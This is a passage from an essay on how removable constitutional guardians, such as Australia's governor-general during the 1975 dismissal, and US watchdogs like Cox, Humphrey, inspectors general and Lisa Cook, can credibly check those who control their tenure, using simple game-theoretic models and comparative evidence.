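Grant (2024), in *Examining how Commonwealth Caribbean Constitutions Enable Prime Ministerial Absolutism*, defends the reserve powers as a way to deter breaches of convention as well as punish them. One of his examples is from Canada in 2008, when Prime Minister Stephen Harper faced defeat in parliament and asked Governor-General Michaëlle Jean to suspend it. She took more than two hours to decide and told Harper that she would not be a rubber stamp. She then agreed on the condition that he shorten the suspension and present a new budget when parliament returned.

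Harper still got what he asked for, so this is weak evidence of deterrence. But it suggests that a governor-general can bargain openly with a prime minister who could seek her recall, at least when she is not threatening his job.

### When is a warning worth the risk?

A small model helps to show when a guardian should give a warning. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

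Suppose a guardian has decided that the government must either change course or be dismissed. The guardian values the government's compliance after a warning at 10. Dismissing a government that has ignored a warning is worth 7. Dismissing it without warning is worth only 6, because the government never had a fair chance to comply. If the government removes the guardian first, the guardian gets 0.

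Let c be the chance that the government complies with a warning, and r the chance that a defiant government removes the guardian in time. Silence is worth 6. A warning is worth

10c + 7(1 − c)(1 − r).

The first term is the value of compliance multiplied by its probability. The second covers the case where the government defies the warning but fails to remove the guardian, who then dismisses the government.

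If the government has a 20% chance of complying, c is 0.2 and the warning is worth 2 + 5.6(1 − r), where r is the chance of removal. This is more than 6 only when r is below about 0.29. The warning is worth about 7 if the chance of removal is 10%, and 4.8 if it is 50%.

| Chance that the government complies | A warning beats silence if the chance of removal is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14% |
| 20% | 29% |
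| 40% | 52% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 60% or more | No limit; a warning never does worse than silence |

If the government has no chance of removing the guardian in time, r is 0 and warning is always the better choice. A warning is then worth at least 7, even if the government is certain to defy it. A guardian who expects compliance at least 60% of the time does no worse by warning, even if defiance would certainly mean removal.

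Kerr believed that Whitlam would not yield, which puts c near zero. Even so, a warning would have been better than silence if the chance of a recall in time was below 14%. A recall within minutes was far less likely than that, so under the model, an ultimatum delivered face to face, as in Rodan's alternative, would have been better than silence.

The guardian can partly control r by choosing how much notice to give. Longer notice gives the government more time to reconsider, but also more time to arrange a removal. Leaving the date open doesn't avoid this problem. *Credible Commitments*, a set of university course notes on strategy, explains that a threat meant to make someone act needs a deadline, because otherwise the other side can stall. During the Cuban missile crisis, Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, said he was prepared to wait for a Soviet answer until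 hell froze over. The notes call this bad strategy, since the Soviets needed only to wait until their missiles were working.

A threat meant to deter someone from acting needs no deadline. The official can make it early, before the government has much reason to remove anyone, and can tie it to a specific step. A reader of Club Troppo's *Unloading the Duelling Constitutional Six Shooters*, a 2018 post by Ken Parish, suggested that Kerr should have told Whitlam he would be dismissed if he advised a half-Senate election without supply. Whitlam would then have known which step to avoid to keep his job.

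### When does it pay to remove the guardian?

The government must also choose whether to wait or remove the guardian first. Suppose that being dismissed would do it 10 units of harm, and that removing the guardian would do it 3, through bad publicity and lost support. If it expects no warning, it must estimate the chance of a surprise dismissal. At a 20% chance, the expected harm from waiting is 2, so the government does better to wait. If the chance is 40%, the expected harm rises to 4, which is more than the harm from removal. Removing the guardian becomes the better choice once the government puts the chance above 30%.

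Nuclear strategists made the same calculation. Daniel Ellsberg was an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military, when he wrote *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). The paper uses the term "critical risk" for the probability of being attacked at which a country would be indifferent between waiting and striking first. Ellsberg pointed out that deterrence could fail even if both countries much preferred peace, because a country that expected an attack might still strike first.

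A warning lets the government avoid the threatened action by complying. Suppose that complying, for instance by calling an election it may lose, would mean a loss of 6 for the government. Removing the guardian would mean a loss of only 3, but may not succeed in time. Suppose removal has a 60% chance of success, and that after a failed attempt the guardian is as likely to carry out the threat as before. The table gives the government's expected loss for each response.

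| Government's estimate of the chance that the guardian will act | Ignore the warning | Comply | Try to remove the guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| 60% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

A warning puts the guardian at risk when the government takes it seriously enough to want the guardian gone but not seriously enough to give in. A government that doubts the warning ignores it, and one that fully believes it complies. Kirkpatrick's claim that a governor-general who hinted at dismissing the government would probably be recalled first may therefore be fair about hints, but a plain warning can be safer.

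This holds only for a certain range of r. If an attempt at removal has no more than a 50% chance of success, it is never the government's best response, however credible the government finds the warning. If the chance is 70% or more, even a government that is sure the guardian will act would rather attempt removal than comply. The two chances in the guardian's calculation are therefore connected, because quick removal makes the guardian more likely to lose office and the government less likely to comply.

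A government facing a threat may also act against someone other than the guardian. Grant describes how ministers in St Kitts and Nevis asked Governor-General Sir Tapley Seaton in 2022 to dismiss Prime Minister Timothy Harris. Seaton replied that the constitution gave him no such power. Harris fired two-thirds of his cabinet, and when his former colleagues brought a motion of no confidence, he dissolved parliament to avoid losing the vote. Seaton posed no threat to Harris, but parliament did, and Harris could dissolve it before it voted him out.

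### The burglar downstairs

Commentators often compare the governor-general and prime minister to gunfighters. Kirkpatrick describes a "high-noon standoff" in which each might shoot first for fear of the other. Parish describes "duelling" six-shooters and thinks Kerr "would have been a mug to pre-warn Whitlam".

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) explains when this fear makes people shoot. Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot in self-defense because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or thinks the other expects him to.

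Schelling used a simple game to test whether the fear of attack reinforces itself until somebody fires. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. He then added a small chance that each player attacks for no good reason, perhaps by mistake.

If that chance is 20% for both players, neither has reason to attack, because holding back is now worth only 0.64 but attacking would be worth 0.4. Both know this, and each knows that the other does too, so their fear doesn't escalate. If one player's chance of attacking rises to 80%, the other does better by attacking first. The player who caused the alarm can foresee this and attacks as well. The tipping point is 50%, below which two rational players who know the odds leave each other alone and above which both attack.

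The guardian and the government can each have a reason to act first if they fear the other will. Suppose the guardian expects the crisis to settle itself unless the government removes the guardian first. To the guardian, a settled crisis is worth 10, dismissing the government without warning is worth 6, and being removed is worth 0. Dismissal is then the better choice once the guardian puts the chance of removal above 40%. Suppose also that the government prefers to remove the guardian once it puts the chance of dismissal above 30%. If each puts the chance that the other will act first at 20%, and both know this, neither acts. If the government's estimate rises to 35%, it prefers removal. A guardian who realizes this will expect to be removed and will dismiss the government at once.

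Schelling's result depends on both players knowing the odds, but Kerr and Whitlam did not know them. According to The Canberra Times, Kerr heard "underlying seriousness" in each of Whitlam's remarks about a race to the palace. Whitlam did not think Kerr would act.

Schelling modeled such mistakes by giving each side an imperfect warning system, which may mistake a seagull for an attacking plane or a plane for a seagull. Making the system less likely to miss an attack generally makes it more likely to raise a false alarm. As each side grows more afraid, it tolerates more false alarms, which gives the other side more to fear, producing an upward spiral that fully informed players avoid. In 1975 the fear grew on only one side. Kerr may have mistaken a joke for an attack, while Whitlam did not foresee his own dismissal.

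The gunfight comparison also makes the two sides seem more equal than they were. Schelling argued that a balance is stable only if neither side can, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. A request for Kerr's recall would not by itself have stopped him from dismissing Whitlam, but once Whitlam was dismissed he could no longer seek Kerr's recall. Whitlam therefore had more to fear from a surprise than Kerr did, and Kerr had less need to act first than the comparison suggests.

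Crowned Republic's *Constitutional Guardian*, a monarchist campaign page, mentions the nuclear deterrent and mutually assured destruction but calls the analogy an exaggeration. The analogy also fails because mutually assured destruction requires both sides to be able to retaliate, which a dismissed prime minister cannot do.

### What makes a removable guardian credible

The most useful protection is a slow removal process. If removing the guardian takes longer than the guardian's deadline, the government cannot escape the threat that way and has to decide whether to comply. If Kerr had given a day's warning or less, the government probably could not have removed him in time, but with several weeks' warning it could have.

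Making dismissal faster helps less, because it also makes the government more afraid of a surprise dismissal. Ellsberg saw the same problem in a plan to put unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have been powerful in a first strike but easy for the Soviets to destroy, so the Soviets would have had reason to strike on weaker suspicion. Ellsberg preferred weapons such as submarine missiles, which could survive an attack without adding much to a first strike. A governor-general who can dismiss a prime minister instantly but has no protection from recall is in a similar position to the missiles in Europe, because the prime minister has reason to seek a recall on weaker suspicion.

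Both sides would be safer if the guardian could not be removed quickly and the government could not be dismissed by surprise. Schelling compared such arrangements to two distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault. He wrote that if one could not afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because only then could they do business together. A governor-general might therefore gain from a firm rule against dismissing a government without notice, but only if the prime minister could not use the notice period to have the governor-general recalled.

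A third party who must approve the removal usually slows it down, and may refuse it. How much this helps the guardian depends on the rules the third party follows. The monarch, for example, need not act on advice from a minister who has lost office. Twomey recounts in *The Unrecognised Reserve Powers* that the Queen applied this rule to Akintola's 1962 request to remove the governor of Western Nigeria, and acted on his advice only once he was premier again.

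The rule protects a governor who has already dismissed the premier, but not one who has only given a warning, so it adds to the advantage of acting in secret.

Parish proposed an approval procedure that would favour warnings. The leaders of the main parties would jointly ask the monarch to follow it whenever a prime minister sought the recall of a governor-general who had warned him. Before acting, the monarch would get written advice from at least two recently retired chief justices on whether there were proper grounds for dismissal and whether the warning's content and timing were fair. The monarch might then delay the recall until the governor-general's deadline had passed.

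In the model, this would push r close to zero for a guardian with a good case, but leave a guardian with a bad case exposed to removal. Its weakness is that the monarch would be relying on an agreement between politicians, which a prime minister about to lose office could advise the monarch to ignore.

The government also has less reason to remove the guardian first if doing so is more politically damaging. If the damage is 6 instead of 3, the government gains by acting first only when it puts the chance of a surprise dismissal above 60%. If removal is as damaging as dismissal, it never gains. A dated, written warning could increase the damage, because a prime minister who then asked for a recall would plainly be trying to escape an ultimatum. Kerr stayed silent, so he had no such document.

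Removing a guardian also achieves less if the successor might dismiss the government too. If the successor would be half as likely to do so as the current guardian, the threshold for striking first again rises from 30% to 60%. If the successor would be at least 70% as likely, the government never gains by removing the guardian. This deters the government only if it does not pick the successor, or if the power belongs to a group whose members agree about when to use it.

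Usually, though, the government chooses the successor, and it may have chosen the guardian too. A government that appoints a compliant guardian makes its own dismissal unlikely from the start and has no need to remove the guardian later. Such a guardian may hold every legal power without deterring the government. But a government can misjudge an appointment, as Whitlam did when he recommended Kerr, who later dismissed him.

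Political scientists have studied a similar choice by dictators. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) describe how armed forces strong enough to protect a state can also threaten it. Paine (2022) notes that in existing theories, rulers put protection against coups ahead of military competence unless they expect a strong outside threat. A prime minister has even less reason than a dictator to want a strong guardian. A dictator needs the army to fight his enemies, whereas a governor-general's power of dismissal can be used against the prime minister himself.

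### Where the model can mislead

In the model, a silent dismissal has a guaranteed payoff of 6, but Kerr's dismissal of Whitlam was risky. Twomey stresses that if Kerr had dissolved parliament before it passed supply, he would have caused the financial crisis he was trying to prevent. She thinks that most likely neither Kerr nor Whitlam had fully worked out how the parliamentary steps would fit with the reserve powers.

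The risk that a dismissal will fail can favour either warning or silence. Suppose any dismissal has a one in five chance of achieving nothing. Silence is then worth 4.8 and a dismissal after a warning 5.6. With a 20% chance of compliance, a warning beats silence whenever the chance of removal is below about 38%, up from 29%. The threshold rises because compliance avoids the risk of a failed dismissal.

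But a warned government can use the time to prepare. If Whitlam had been able to alert Labor's senators before they helped to pass supply, a dismissal after a warning might have been worth less than one without a warning. If the warned dismissal is worth 4, even a guardian whom the government cannot remove should warn only if the chance of compliance is above one in three.

The model also covers only one crisis, but a surprise dismissal affects later ones too. Later prime ministers know that a governor-general may act without warning, so they have more reason to appoint someone compliant or to seek a recall early. Schelling argued that a country not planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to see that. Sam Mostyn's statement that she would not dismiss a prime minister without warning offers similar reassurance, although a prime minister cannot check it in advance.

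Some uncertainty may help the guardian. Schelling thought that a threat could influence an opponent even if its outcome was uncertain, because people respond to risks as well as certainties. A prime minister might behave better because he cannot tell exactly what would get him dismissed. Davidson sees more danger in the vagueness, which he argues can undermine a governor-general's reputation and authority during an acute dispute. His concern seems stronger than Schelling's point when recall is easy, since a prime minister who can't tell what the governor-general will do may seek a recall first.

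The most serious limitation is that the guardian's values rest on the guardian's own judgment. A guardian who has misjudged the crisis can do the same arithmetic and conclude that a silent dismissal is best. Suppose such a dismissal benefits the country by 6 when the guardian is right and harms it by 10 when the guardian is wrong. It then does more good than harm on average only if the guardian is right more than 62.5% of the time.

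A warning gives the government a chance to correct the guardian's mistake. The government might show that the money will last longer than the guardian thinks, or that a settlement is close. If the guardian will not listen, removal may be the best result for the country, even though it scores 0 in the model. Papua New Guinea was better off in 1991 because its government could get rid of Sir Serei Eri within days.

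## What do other watchdogs removable by those they watch show?

Many officials besides governors-general have to check someone who has a say over their jobs. American prosecutors and auditors have investigated the president who could dismiss them, and central bank governors raise interest rates when the government wants them lower. Their experience helps show what legal protection does for such officials, although none of them holds a power quite like a governor-general's.

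### Archibald Cox and Leon Jaworski

In May 1973 Elliot Richardson, President Richard Nixon's new attorney general, appointed the Harvard law professor Archibald Cox as special prosecutor. Cox was to investigate the burglary of the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building and the White House's part in covering it up. Senators had insisted on a special prosecutor before they would confirm Richardson. Cox belonged to the Justice Department and so ultimately worked for Nixon, but a department regulation allowed the attorney general to remove him only for "extraordinary improprieties".

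In July a former White House aide revealed that Nixon taped his own conversations. Cox subpoenaed nine of the recordings. Judge John Sirica ordered Nixon to hand them over for private inspection, and an appeals court upheld the order on 12 October. Nixon offered a compromise instead. Senator John Stennis, who was 72 and hard of hearing, would check written summaries against the tapes, and Cox would ask for no more.

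Cox explained at a televised press conference on Saturday 20 October why he could not accept this. Nixon ordered Richardson to dismiss him. Richardson refused, because of his promise to the Senate, and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left (he said he had resigned, but the White House said it had fired him). That made the solicitor general, Robert Bork, acting attorney general, and Bork signed the letter dismissing Cox. By the end of the evening, FBI agents had sealed Cox's offices and the White House had announced the abolition of the special prosecution force.

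Newspapers called the dismissal the Saturday Night Massacre. Protest telegrams reached Washington in record numbers, and members of the House introduced resolutions to impeach Nixon. Three days after the dismissal, Nixon's lawyer told Sirica that the president would hand over the tapes after all.

Nixon also had to accept a new prosecutor. At the start of November, Bork appointed Leon Jaworski, a Texas lawyer, on better terms than Cox's. Nixon promised not to dismiss Jaworski or limit his independence without first consulting eight members of Congress and getting their consensus in favour. The eight were the party leaders in each house and the senior members from both parties on the two judiciary committees.

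Jaworski kept Cox's staff. In March 1974 a grand jury indicted seven of Nixon's former aides and associates, and in April Jaworski subpoenaed recordings of 64 more conversations. Nixon's lawyers argued that the courts had no authority to settle a dispute between a president and his own subordinate. In July the Supreme Court ruled against Nixon by eight votes to none. It held that the regulation protecting Jaworski had the force of law while it remained in effect, so Jaworski could take the president to court. One of the tapes showed Nixon approving a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the FBI's investigation, and he resigned on 9 August.

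Cox also had legal protection, but it did not prevent his dismissal. Judge Gerhard Gesell ruled that November that the dismissal had been illegal, since nobody had accused Cox of an extraordinary impropriety. But Cox had not brought the case and did not ask for his job back. The dismissal failed mainly because of the political backlash, but also because the prosecutors, the grand jury and Sirica's order were all still in place the Monday after it.

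The law gave Jaworski more protection, but that protection depended on politics. Nixon's attorney general could have revoked the regulation, as the Supreme Court pointed out, and then dismissed him. The regulation gave Jaworski the right to sue and made clear to everyone what would count as a breach, but it stayed in force because Nixon feared another public outcry like the one that followed Archibald Cox's firing in October 1973.

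Cox's openness probably helped as well. By the time Nixon dismissed him, television audiences knew what he was asking for and why he would not drop the demand. Two years later, Kerr kept his intentions secret. An open refusal suited Cox because he needed public support and could not end the dispute himself, whereas Kerr could end his with a letter of dismissal.

### Roosevelt's letters to Humphrey

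American law had already dealt with a more ordinary removal, that of an official who simply disagreed with the president. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair business practices, and the law that created it let a president remove a commissioner for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to remove William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner with five years left in his term. The Supreme Court's official report of the case reproduces Roosevelt's letters. He first asked Humphrey to resign, without criticising his work. He then wrote that he did not feel "your mind and my mind go along together", and when Humphrey still refused to go, he dismissed him in one sentence.

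In 1935 the Court decided unanimously that Roosevelt had broken the law. In the opinion, which Teaching American History reprints as *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, Justice George Sutherland wrote that someone who holds office only at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence against the latter's will". Australia's governor-general likewise holds office "during the Queen's pleasure", which in practice means the prime minister's.

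Humphrey had died in February 1934, before the ruling. He had maintained until his death that he was still a commissioner, and his estate was suing for his salary.

It helped his successors a great deal. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies whose leaders a president could remove only for cause. Presidents mostly left those leaders alone, along with some officials who had no such protection in writing. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in 2026 that the law had never protected members of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, but that this had generally made no difference to their independence. A shared expectation evidently provided much of their protection, as a convention does in Australia.

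### *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Donald Trump stopped observing that expectation. In March 2025 he dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, saying their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. He did not allege neglect or malfeasance. A district judge ordered the government to let Slaughter work, but the Supreme Court suspended the order while it considered the case, so she was out of office for months while *Humphrey's Executor* was still formally good law.

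On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so officials who exercise it must answer to him, and he must answer to the voters. Otherwise, Roberts argued, voters cannot tell whom to blame. He also doubted that protected agencies are independent, quoting an article Elena Kagan wrote before she became a judge, which argued that shielding officials from the president tends to increase Congress's authority over them. Kagan, now a justice, dissented.

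In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor quoted Sutherland's sentence and argued that some decisions, such as those on nuclear energy and workplace safety, should not depend on who is in favour with the president. Roberts and Sotomayor both expect officials whom the president can dismiss to do more of what he wants, which Roberts counts as democracy and Sotomayor as a danger. Australians disagree about recall in the same way, and its defenders say that an unelected governor-general needs someone to answer to.

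According to Fortune (2026), presidents may now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, with one important exception, the central bank. The ruling's effect on someone like Cox is less clear. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which an independent counsel investigating the president or senior officials could be fired only for just cause. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, notes that the Court relied on *Humphrey's Executor* in that case. The Court might still treat an independent counsel differently because the position ranks below the head of an agency, but a president who wanted to dismiss one would have a much better argument today than Nixon had.

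### Inspectors general and a 30-day rule

Inspectors general look for fraud and waste inside government departments, and the president has always been able to remove them. During his first term, Trump dismissed several and gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence. Congress responded in 2022, according to Law & Crime, by requiring a president to give it 30 days' notice of a removal, with a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons".

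On 24 January 2025, the fifth day of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice. Each got the same two-sentence email about "changing priorities", as AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports. All but two of the cabinet departments with an inspector general lost theirs.

Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law and said they "deserved better from their government", but she did not reinstate them (Government Executive, 2025). To get their jobs back before the end of the case, they had to show irreparable harm. If she reinstated them, Trump could send Congress the proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. Reyes held that being unable to work for 30 days was not irreparable, according to Bloomberg Law's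 *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). FEDmanager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General* adds that the Senate had already confirmed some of their successors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* still listed the case as ongoing in August 2026.

The inspectors had a clear legal right, and Trump violated it with few consequences. Congress was supposed to use the 30 days to object, but it never got them, and the Senate then helped fill the vacancies. Nixon faced a Congress controlled by the other party, and Trump did not. This probably explains more of the difference between 1973 and 2025 than the wording of the rules does.

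Hampton Dellinger did better for a few weeks after Trump dismissed him in February 2025, because court orders kept him in office while he fought the decision. He led the Office of Special Counsel, which protects government whistleblowers and, despite its name, has nothing to do with prosecutors like Cox. He challenged the administration's mass firing of recently hired staff, and a federal board halted several of the dismissals (Fortune, 2025). On 1 March a judge ruled that he could stay until 2029 unless Trump had proper cause to remove him. An appeals court soon let the removal take effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cleared to Oust Head of Whistleblower Office for Now*, and Dellinger dropped the case. A dismissed watchdog can evidently still act if somebody delays the removal, much as Italeli did in Tuvalu while the Queen considered her reply.

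### Lisa Cook's fifteen months

Lisa Cook has lasted far longer. She is one of seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 a housing official accused Cook in an online post of claiming two homes as her main residence to get cheaper mortgages in 2021, before she joined the bank. She denies fraud. Within half an hour of the post, Trump used social media to call for her resignation, and five days later he sent a letter dismissing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years.

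The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026) on the same day as *Slaughter* and reached the opposite result, by five votes to four. Roberts again wrote for the majority. He distinguished the Federal Reserve because the early national banks had also been free of presidential control, and because even a suspicion of political interference could damage the currency.

He rejected the government's claims that courts could not review what a president counts as "cause" and that almost any concern about a governor's conduct was enough. He also rejected Cook's argument that only misconduct in office counts. The test is whether the alleged wrong shows that a governor is unfit, or whether the president just wants a "more congenial" replacement. The Court did not decide whether the allegations about Cook's mortgages met this test. She won because Trump had not given her proper notice of the evidence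 or a chance to answer it before he dismissed her.

The most valuable part of the ruling for a guardian in a crisis is that courts may keep a governor in office while the case goes on. The government had argued that courts could only award back pay afterwards, which is all that Humphrey's heirs received. Roberts replied that this would let a president keep a governor out for a very long time without substantial cause.

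The Court also said that Trump could try again. Roberts had mentioned in passing a formal "committee of inquiry" that President Taft set up before dismissing two officials, as an example of more procedure than the law requires. The White House then created a committee of the same name, made up of Trump's chief economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and his appointee as head of another agency. It first demanded that Cook appear on 6 November 2026. That day both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026).

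ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that Cook has declined to attend. Her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision Trump had already made. The committee has said it may hold her absence against her. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) dates the hearing to 14 December. Cook was still a governor in early December, more than 15 months after Trump's letter. If he dismisses her again, the courts will have to decide whether the accusation is serious enough to justify dismissal, a question they avoided in June.

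One reason Roberts gave for setting the bar fairly high was that, if any misstep could serve as a pretext, this would "surely weigh on" a governor "as he decided what to say and how to vote". He cited no evidence for this, and it is hard to find any in one person's voting record. Economists have looked for evidence by comparing countries.

### Do secure central bankers deliver lower inflation?

A government facing an election often wants low interest rates, which help employment now and may raise prices later. The usual argument for an independent central bank is that a governor whom ministers cannot easily dismiss can better resist their pressure, so inflation should be lower.

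In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti tested this on up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each bank's founding law on 16 features, from 0 for the least independence to 1 for the most. Rules about the governor made up a fifth of the combined index and limits on lending to the government made up half, so the index measures much more than security of tenure. A law that allowed the governor's dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scored 0.83 on that feature, and one that let the government dismiss the governor unconditionally scored 0. A governor-general would be near the bottom of this dismissal scale.

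Laws can be misleading, so Cukierman and his colleagues also counted how often each central bank changed its governor. A turnover rate of 0.25 a year means governors last four years on average. Argentina's rate was 0.93, or a new governor about every 13 months. In rich countries the rate was seldom above 0.2. Where governors change more often than governments, they are unlikely to resist a government for long.

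Rich countries whose central banks had more legal independence tended to have lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no clear difference, but those that frequently replaced their central bank governors had higher inflation. Governments in many of these countries probably ignored the law when it suited them. Humphrey and the inspectors general were also removed despite their legal protections.

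None of this proves that secure governors cause low inflation. High inflation can lead a government to dismiss its governor, and the government may be right to do so if he has let prices rise out of control. In *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan found, using data on 137 countries, that high inflation makes a governor's early exit more likely. Cukierman and his colleagues had also seen signs that inflation and governors' job security affect each other.

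Low inflation and central bank independence may also share a cause. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that where banks and other financial firms strongly oppose inflation, they press governments both to keep prices stable and to give the central bank its independence. A country without that lobby could make its central bank independent by law and see little effect on inflation.

Turnover is an imperfect measure of independence, because a central bank governor who always obeys the government may stay for decades. Arthur Burns, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 1970 to 1978, had the same legal protection that Cook has. Nixon could still put pressure on him without dismissing him, and Nixon's tapes record him pushing Burns for looser monetary policy before the 1972 election. Economists still argue about how far Burns gave way.

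Guillermo Vuletin and Ling Zhu (2011) dealt with part of this difficulty in *Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* by separating changes of governor according to who took over. Inflation tended to rise when a government replaced a governor early with an ally, but not after other changes. This is better evidence than a simple count of changes, and it suggests that the choice of successor matters at least as much as the removal.

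Legal protection looks more effective in more recent work. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020), in *More Effective Than We Thought*, studied 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013 and found that greater legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation, especially in democracies. Many of these countries had reformed their laws since the period that Cukierman and his colleagues covered. But they had often made other economic reforms at around the same time, so the effect of any one reform is hard to isolate.

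Carola Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, used country reports to record when governments pressured their central banks after 2010. About one bank in ten faced pressure in an average year, nearly always for looser policy, and higher inflation tended to follow. Her data include threats that never end in a removal, which a count of dismissals would leave out.

Turkey is about as clear an example of the suspected mechanism as a single country can be. In March 2021 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed the central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, two days after the bank sharply raised interest rates. Ağbal was the third governor he had removed in under two years. Ağbal's successor began cutting rates that September, and in 2022 annual inflation passed 80%. Energy prices were rising everywhere by then, but few other countries had inflation near that level.

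On balance, the research supports Roberts's guess that fear of removal affects decisions, but it does not show how large the effect is or that a better law alone would end it.

### A power that may be used once

Central bankers and prosecutors work over years. Removing Cook, for example, would affect every vote until her term ends in 2038. A governor-general who has decided to dismiss a prime minister needs only a few minutes to do it. Reyes thought 30 days' notice too short to matter to an inspector general, but it would have outlasted Kerr's crisis, which ran from 16 October to 11 November. Back pay or a favourable ruling two years later would have been useless to him. Cook's remedy, which kept her in office during the dispute, is the only American one that would help a governor-general whom a prime minister was trying to remove.

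When an investigator is removed, a successor can continue the work from the files, as Jaworski did after Cox. But a governor-general recalled before he acts leaves no work for a successor to continue, and the prime minister chooses that successor.

Fear of removal also affects officials differently when they make many small decisions. A central banker who fears removal can give way by a quarter of a percentage point on interest rates, and nobody can be sure that he did. A governor-general can't dismiss a prime minister by degrees, so if he fears removal he can either drop the idea or hide it until he acts, as Kerr did.

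The largest difference from a governor-general is that none of these watchdogs could dismiss the person who threatened them. Cox could collect evidence against Nixon, but only Congress could remove Nixon. If Trump leaves Cook alone, interest rates may be higher than he wants, but he will still be president. An Australian prime minister who could not have the governor-general recalled would have no defence against being dismissed in an afternoon. Sutherland's argument for protecting Humphrey applies to a governor-general too, but a protected governor-general could mistakenly dismiss the country's elected government.

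## Would secure tenure solve the problem?

Australians have voted once on new rules for removing their head of state, and the proposal would have made removal easier. On 6 November 1999 they voted on whether to replace the Queen and the governor-general with a president, who would have the governor-general's powers, including the power to dismiss the prime minister. The prime minister could have removed the president by signing a document.

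### The 1999 model

The proposal came from a convention of 152 delegates that met in February 1998. NSW Parliament's *Constitutional Monarchy or Republic?*, a research paper from before the vote, describes it as a compromise between two groups. The Australian Republican Movement, the main campaign for a republic, had wanted parliament to both appoint and remove the president. Supporters of Richard McGarvie, a former governor of Victoria, thought a prime minister must be able to remove the head of state. The convention proposed giving parliament the power to appoint the president and the prime minister the power to remove them. Only 73 delegates voted for the result, while 57 voted against it and 22 abstained.

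Appointing a president would have been slow because it required a committee to take nominations from the public, the prime minister to propose a name, the opposition leader to second it, and two thirds of all members of parliament to agree.

The Referendum Taskforce, a unit in the prime minister's department, explained the removal rules in section 62 to a parliamentary committee in 1999. The prime minister could remove the president "by instrument signed by the Prime Minister" and "with effect immediately", and then had 30 days to seek the approval of the House of Representatives, unless the House expired or was dissolved in that time or an election was already pending. The House's failure to approve the removal did "not operate to reinstate the President who was removed". The drafters added this rule because people had complained that an earlier version was unclear on the point.

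The convention had wanted a defeat in the House over a president's removal to count as a vote of no confidence in the prime minister. The drafters left this out, partly because it was unclear whether such a vote would bring down the prime minister alone or the whole government. A self-described constitutional conservative who gave evidence at a hearing (Parliament of Australia, 1999) would have kept the rule, but thought leaving it out made no practical difference because removing a president would always be a matter of confidence. He was probably right about the politics, but in law a prime minister who lost the vote would have stayed in office and the president would not have been reinstated.

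### Was this any different from recall?

Supporters of the model said it changed little. Wendy Machin, the republican movement's deputy chair, wrote that a prime minister could already dismiss a governor-general with "just a courtesy call to the Queen", and that the republic would at least make the prime minister answer to the House. Her column appears in an opponent's leaflet, *The questions you should ask at a meeting on the republic* (Spencer-Salt, 1999). David Jackson, a barrister who favoured a republic, also said in evidence that he saw no great difference from the existing position (Parliament of Australia, *Joint Select Committee on the Republic Referendum*, 1999).

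Neither system required grounds for removal. But in a recall, the palace wants written advice and asks questions, and the governor-general keeps every power in the meantime. Section 62 would have abolished this interval, which saved Italeli in Tuvalu and would probably have protected Kerr.

Harry Evans, the Clerk of the Senate and its most senior official, made this point in a submission published by the Parliament of Australia (1999). He accepted that a prime minister could already, in effect, dismiss a governor-general, and called this a defect that reformers ought to fix. But he said that having to approach the Queen could at least cause difficulty or delay. He also thought that writing the power down would encourage its use. He compared the arrangement to a game in which the captain of the winning team could change the umpire partway through, and a captain who expected to be sent off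 would have "a great incentive to strike first".

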